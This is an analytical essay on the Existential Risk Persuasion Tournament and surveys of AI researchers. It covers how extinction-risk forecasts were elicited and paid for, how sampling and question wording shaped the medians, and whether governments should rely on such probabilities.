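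The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the last, the teams looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

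### What participants were paid for

For questions that would resolve soon, FRI set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. It could not do this for extinction by 2100, so it asked each participant for her own probability and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say. FRI paid nothing for her own probability, but paid more for predictions that were closer to the group's answers. It also gave cash prizes for the explanations and comments that teammates voted most useful.

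| Answer | Payment | What the answer represents |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a near-term event | Bonus in 2024 or 2030 under a proper scoring rule | A belief, with a reason to report it honestly |
| Own probability of extinction by 2100 | None | A belief, as far as the participant was careful and candid |
| Prediction of superforecasters' or experts' answers | Bonus for closeness | A belief about other people's opinions |
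| Written explanation | Prize by teammates' vote | What the team found useful |

FRI's report on the XPT mainly uses participants' own probabilities, which Karger calls unincentivised, and the 3% and 0.38% are medians of those. Hadshar says that the tournament's long-run forecasts "were incentivized" by reciprocal scoring and lists this among its advantages over ordinary surveys, but that is true only of the predictions about other people. *The Extinction Tournament* is more accurate when it says that the exercise mostly consisted of asking people with good records for their honest impressions.

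Asking for beliefs separately from predictions was sensible, because AI experts asked only to predict superforecasters' answers would not have recorded their own views. But the experts had no financial reason to think hard about those views. Predicting what careful people would say may have made them think harder about their own answers, though no one can tell how much, since everyone was asked for both.

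Participants may also have cared about their teammates' opinion of them. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 1% or less, so a superforecaster who raised their estimate to 10% would have had to defend an unusual view to the people who voted on the prizes.

### The estimates

The table gives the medians at the end of the tournament. The rows for any cause cover experts on all subjects, and the rows for AI and nuclear war cover only specialists in those fields.

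| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about natural causes (the fourth row), where anyone can start from the record of asteroid impacts. They disagreed about AI and nuclear war, for which there is no such record. This is evidence against Karger's earlier idea that experts might simply give higher numbers for everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities.

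The AI experts' median of 3% comes from only 29 answers, which varied widely. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. If the 29 had been a random sample of AI specialists, a 95% confidence interval for the median of all specialists would run from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. Those two answers lie just inside the quartiles, so the interval could be nearly as wide as 0.25% to 12%. It accounts only for sampling error, not for bias from the experts having volunteered or for the possibility that they are all wrong.

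A set of medians also may not match any one person's beliefs. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Other causes may explain part of the difference, and part may arise because the median forecaster on one question is not the same person as on the next. A planner who needs consistent figures for several risks should therefore work from individual participants' answers and combine them afterwards.

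People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others too. Karger suggests that they may see the world as fragile, or may expect AI to make biological and nuclear risks worse. He says the data can't distinguish these views from plain optimism or pessimism. If temperament explains much of the pattern, a person's estimate for AI partly measures how worried they are in general.

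### Four months of argument

FRI hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. In the private first stage, the median probability of extinction from AI was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

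Even this much convergence is doubtful, because a median can fall when worried people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. A commenter under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger considers the departures a serious problem for measuring changes of opinion but not for the final estimates, because he thinks those who left would probably not have moved much. He adds that news about AI safety during those months may have reassured some experts.

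In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

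Participants had more mundane explanations. One, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent, but others reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

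FRI then tested whether better discussion would reduce the disagreement. It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls with experts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 30. The sceptics began with a median probability of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and the concerned group with 25%, and the two groups barely converged. Karger believes they understood each other's arguments by the end, so poor discussion can't fully explain the disagreement in the XPT. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer to the most useful question that would resolve by 2030 would close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

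Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. FRI also asked about the next thousand years, and widened the question to include the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics put this at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The wider definition accounts for some of the increase. But people can differ by a factor of 250 about this century and roughly agree about the long run, so a question that stops at 2100 partly measures how soon they expect a catastrophe.

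Estimates also depend on when respondents assume advanced AI will arrive. In a survey after the XPT, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour in all kinds of work, arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament, so the increases are only approximate.

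Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI went back to a few of them in May 2023, and most didn't want to change their answers. That is mild evidence that early news about chatbots made little difference to them, but it can't show what they would say now.

### Who chooses to take part

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to take part, and says FRI does not claim they represent experts in general. Some invitations went out through the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to do good and has long been concerned with extinction. The recruitment notice on the movement's online forum, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, quoted Will MacAskill, a philosopher and founder of the movement, calling participation a very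 high-impact activity. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended an effective altruism meetup.

These ties suggest that the experts were more worried than their colleagues, but Karger points out that the people most afraid of AI may have preferred to spend their time reducing the danger rather than take part. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. The superforecasters who did sign up may therefore have been more worried than those who didn't, and even so their median estimate was only 0.38%.

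People willing to debate human extinction for months may also differ from others in temperament. A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that superforecasters join tournaments routinely, whereas an expert who joins one is making an unusual decision. Such an expert may also be more open to unusual conclusions. The experts' high dropout rate fits this idea, but nobody has tested it, and lack of time would explain the dropout rate equally well.

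Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30% on a question much like FRI's, while the XPT superforecasters said 9%. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the site is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk. Both groups were practised forecasters, and nobody could show that either was right.

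No payment formula can correct for the views of people who never answered. An organiser could draw names at random from a defined population, record who refused, and ask those people one short question. If their answers differed sharply from the participants', readers would at least know the direction of the bias.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, asking them about the future of their field. Karger regards this defined population as an advantage over his own tournament, because readers can treat the respondents as a subset of a group they care about. Respondents receive the same amount whatever they answer, so their figures, like the XPT's, are given without a financial incentive to be accurate. They also answer a questionnaire instead of spending months on the subject.

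The main weakness is that most of the people invited don't reply. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. Suppose half of the 15% who answered put the probability at 5% or more. Then between 7.5% and 92.5% of everyone invited held that view. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply, such as that their views are similar to those of the people who did.

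The wording also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome but specified the cause as humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, the median answer was 10%. An outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome with any cause, so the two figures can't both describe what AI researchers as a group believe. Mentioning loss of control may have made respondents think of a scenario that the general question did not. AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026, so the 2023 results are better evidence of how answers depend on wording than of what researchers think today.

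The researchers' 5% and the XPT experts' 3% are also answers to different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that the researchers were more worried about extinction. The XPT experts estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The general AI Impacts question had no deadline and included futures in which billions of people survive but no longer control their fate.

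FRI has also set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts about AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger said he preferred repeated surveys because busy experts drop out of long tournaments, and because few participants changed their minds in the XPT, so their first answers were the valuable part. He compared the aim to that of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked economists' expectations since the 1960s. A standing panel makes it easier to tell a change in opinion from a change in membership, if each report compares the same people's answers over time.

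### People who predict others well

The XPT's paid predictions had a second purpose. In their 2022 report on existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy scores leave out much of what policy debates need. They propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements about long-run scenarios, which questions are worth asking, which explanations are insightful and which precautions would do the most good. They argue that even a modest gain in knowledge, reaching only one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

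An analyst could give more weight to the estimates of people who predict others' forecasts well, if those people are also better judges of the world. In the XPT, this would have lowered the estimates considerably. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting others' forecasts gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts.

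This pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% and assumes the superforecasters agree will predict their median almost perfectly, while someone who puts it at 12% and makes the same assumption will be far off. Low estimates would then go with high scores even if nobody had any special insight. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, as they would if they assumed others shared their views.

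Projection doesn't explain everything. Superforecasters who only projected their own views should have predicted the experts' views badly, but they predicted them about as well as the experts did. The superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and knowing one's friends' opinions is not evidence about AI. The best predictors among them also gave estimates well below their own group's median, which projection alone would not explain, though 16 people are too few to conclude much from.

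The measure may still be useful for near-term questions, where organisers can check it against results. For extinction, it would be unwise to shift weight from the 3% estimate to the 0.24% estimate based on five people. It would be similarly unwise to favour superforecasters as a group, since the Forecasting Research Institute found them no more accurate than experts on the questions that had resolved.

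### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the XPT the best exercise of its kind but conclude that governments should not rely on its results. They argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts. If officials forbid a company to release an AI model because of a probability, they must be able to explain where the probability came from.

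Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability estimate of human extinction from AI. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when estimating the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. But AI has caused no extinctions, and comparisons with the industrial revolution or the disappearance of animal species don't show whether people can control a superintelligent machine. The second is to use theory. An astronomer can use physics to extend the record of small asteroid impacts to larger ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and government. The third is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, which people usually trust because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections is no more reason to believe her about AI and extinction than about an alien landing.

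The XPT results support much of this. The two groups agreed about natural causes of extinction but disagreed about AI, for which there are no comparable records or physics to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' explanations and found speculation without a quantitative model, for example about whether an AI system might look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

Their claim that nobody could detect an exaggerated small probability is too strong. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. So many are needed because the two forecasters give different answers on only about one question in a hundred,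 when the true probability is below 1%. An organiser who asked only about rare events would need far fewer questions, as the example of the two volcanologists showed. For extinction, the main obstacle is the one they raise first, that skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. They say that AI attracts researchers who expect it to change the world, and that a high estimate can signal commitment to AI safety. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely that an unsure forecaster will choose the upper end of her range. This last claim needs qualifying, which they partly do in a footnote. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best to report the average of the probabilities she considers possible. If she gives equal weight to 0.01% and 2%, she should report about 1%,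 which is her overall probability even though it is much higher than 0.01%. In any case, the XPT did not score anyone's own estimate of extinction by 2100.

Their warning about future tournaments is more persuasive. Now that FRI has published the XPT medians, anyone paid to predict a new panel's answers can start from those medians, and readers might mistake the similar answers that result for growing agreement. The risk is greatest when people are paid this way, but people who are unsure of their own view may also stay close to the published figures.

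One argument for using the estimates, which Tetlock and colleagues made against Taleb, is that precautions rest on unstated probabilities anyway. Karger adds that published figures give people something definite to disagree with. People also act on subjective probabilities when they make serious decisions based on a company's share price, which reflects investors' guesses about whether the company will go bankrupt, even though it can't do so often enough to supply a frequency. But an investor who thinks a share price is wrong can make money by correcting it, whereas nobody can make money by correcting a survey median or a market on extinction.

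A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied, in another footnote, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. The dispute is mainly about who bears that burden, and better forecasting would not settle it. Given an estimate of "somewhere between 0.01% and 10%", someone who thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe will see a reason to act, while someone who thinks regulators should have to show that the systems are dangerous will see a reason to wait.

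In a 2020 review, Beard, Rowe and Fox compared the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers and usefulness for policy, and found that none was best overall. In a reply the same year, the risk analyst Seth Baum observed that the easier methods tend to give poorer results. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of a catastrophe, and that analysts should start from the decision. If a precaution is cheap and has other benefits, officials can adopt it whether the risk is 3% or 0.003%. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, so the two sides disagree less on this than their general statements suggest.

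In the XPT, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of eight, but this mattered little for deciding where the next researcher should go. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where no one was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters eventually put nuclear war first.

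Differences between estimates matter a great deal in a calculation that multiplies the probability of extinction by the number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction corresponds to 240 million expected deaths and a 0.38% chance to about 30 million. Either figure would justify a large effort. But when FRI first showed members of the public examples of small probabilities, their median estimate for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, which corresponds to fewer than 300 expected deaths. Surveys should not determine a budget by themselves when their results can range from 300 to 240 million expected deaths, depending on whom the organisers ask and how.

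The economist Matt Clancy used the figures more carefully in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which asks whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger of engineered pandemics. He calls the XPT forecasts the gold standard for estimating that danger, but warns that this doesn't make them correct. His results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. Karger considers this comparison the best use of the estimates, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice between them and, if so, how uncertain the conclusion is. He also warns that the truth may lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates, so analysts should try values beyond it too.

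Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these numbers can justify a burdensome restriction by itself. But their evidence does not support their claim that policy-makers should ignore surveys that simply report researchers' combined estimates. Such a survey is poor evidence about the risk but reasonable evidence about what its respondents believe, which officials may have good reason to want to know.

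### What a report should disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their process and the evidence they considered, and praise the XPT for doing so. For extinction estimates, the most important addition is what each answer was paid for. A report should separate unpaid beliefs from paid predictions of other people's answers, and print the payment rule in the words participants saw. It should also say whether participants had already seen other people's estimates or the medians of an earlier survey.

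Survey organisers should publish the full question next to the result, including the deadline, the definition of extinction or disempowerment, and whether people answered in percentages or odds, since the two formats can produce very different numbers. If different people saw different wordings, the organisers should report the results for each wording separately.

Readers also need to know how the organisers found participants, how many people they invited, how many answered and how many dropped out. They need the first and last answers of the same people to judge whether opinions changed. Surveys should report the spread of answers with every median. Publishing anonymised individual answers would also let analysts combine each person's estimates for several risks, instead of mixing different people's beliefs.

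The best-known figure from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a 3% probability that AI will reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. This was the median answer of 29 AI specialists who volunteered for the four-month tournament in 2022. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The specialists had discussed the question with other participants, and they earned nothing for this answer.
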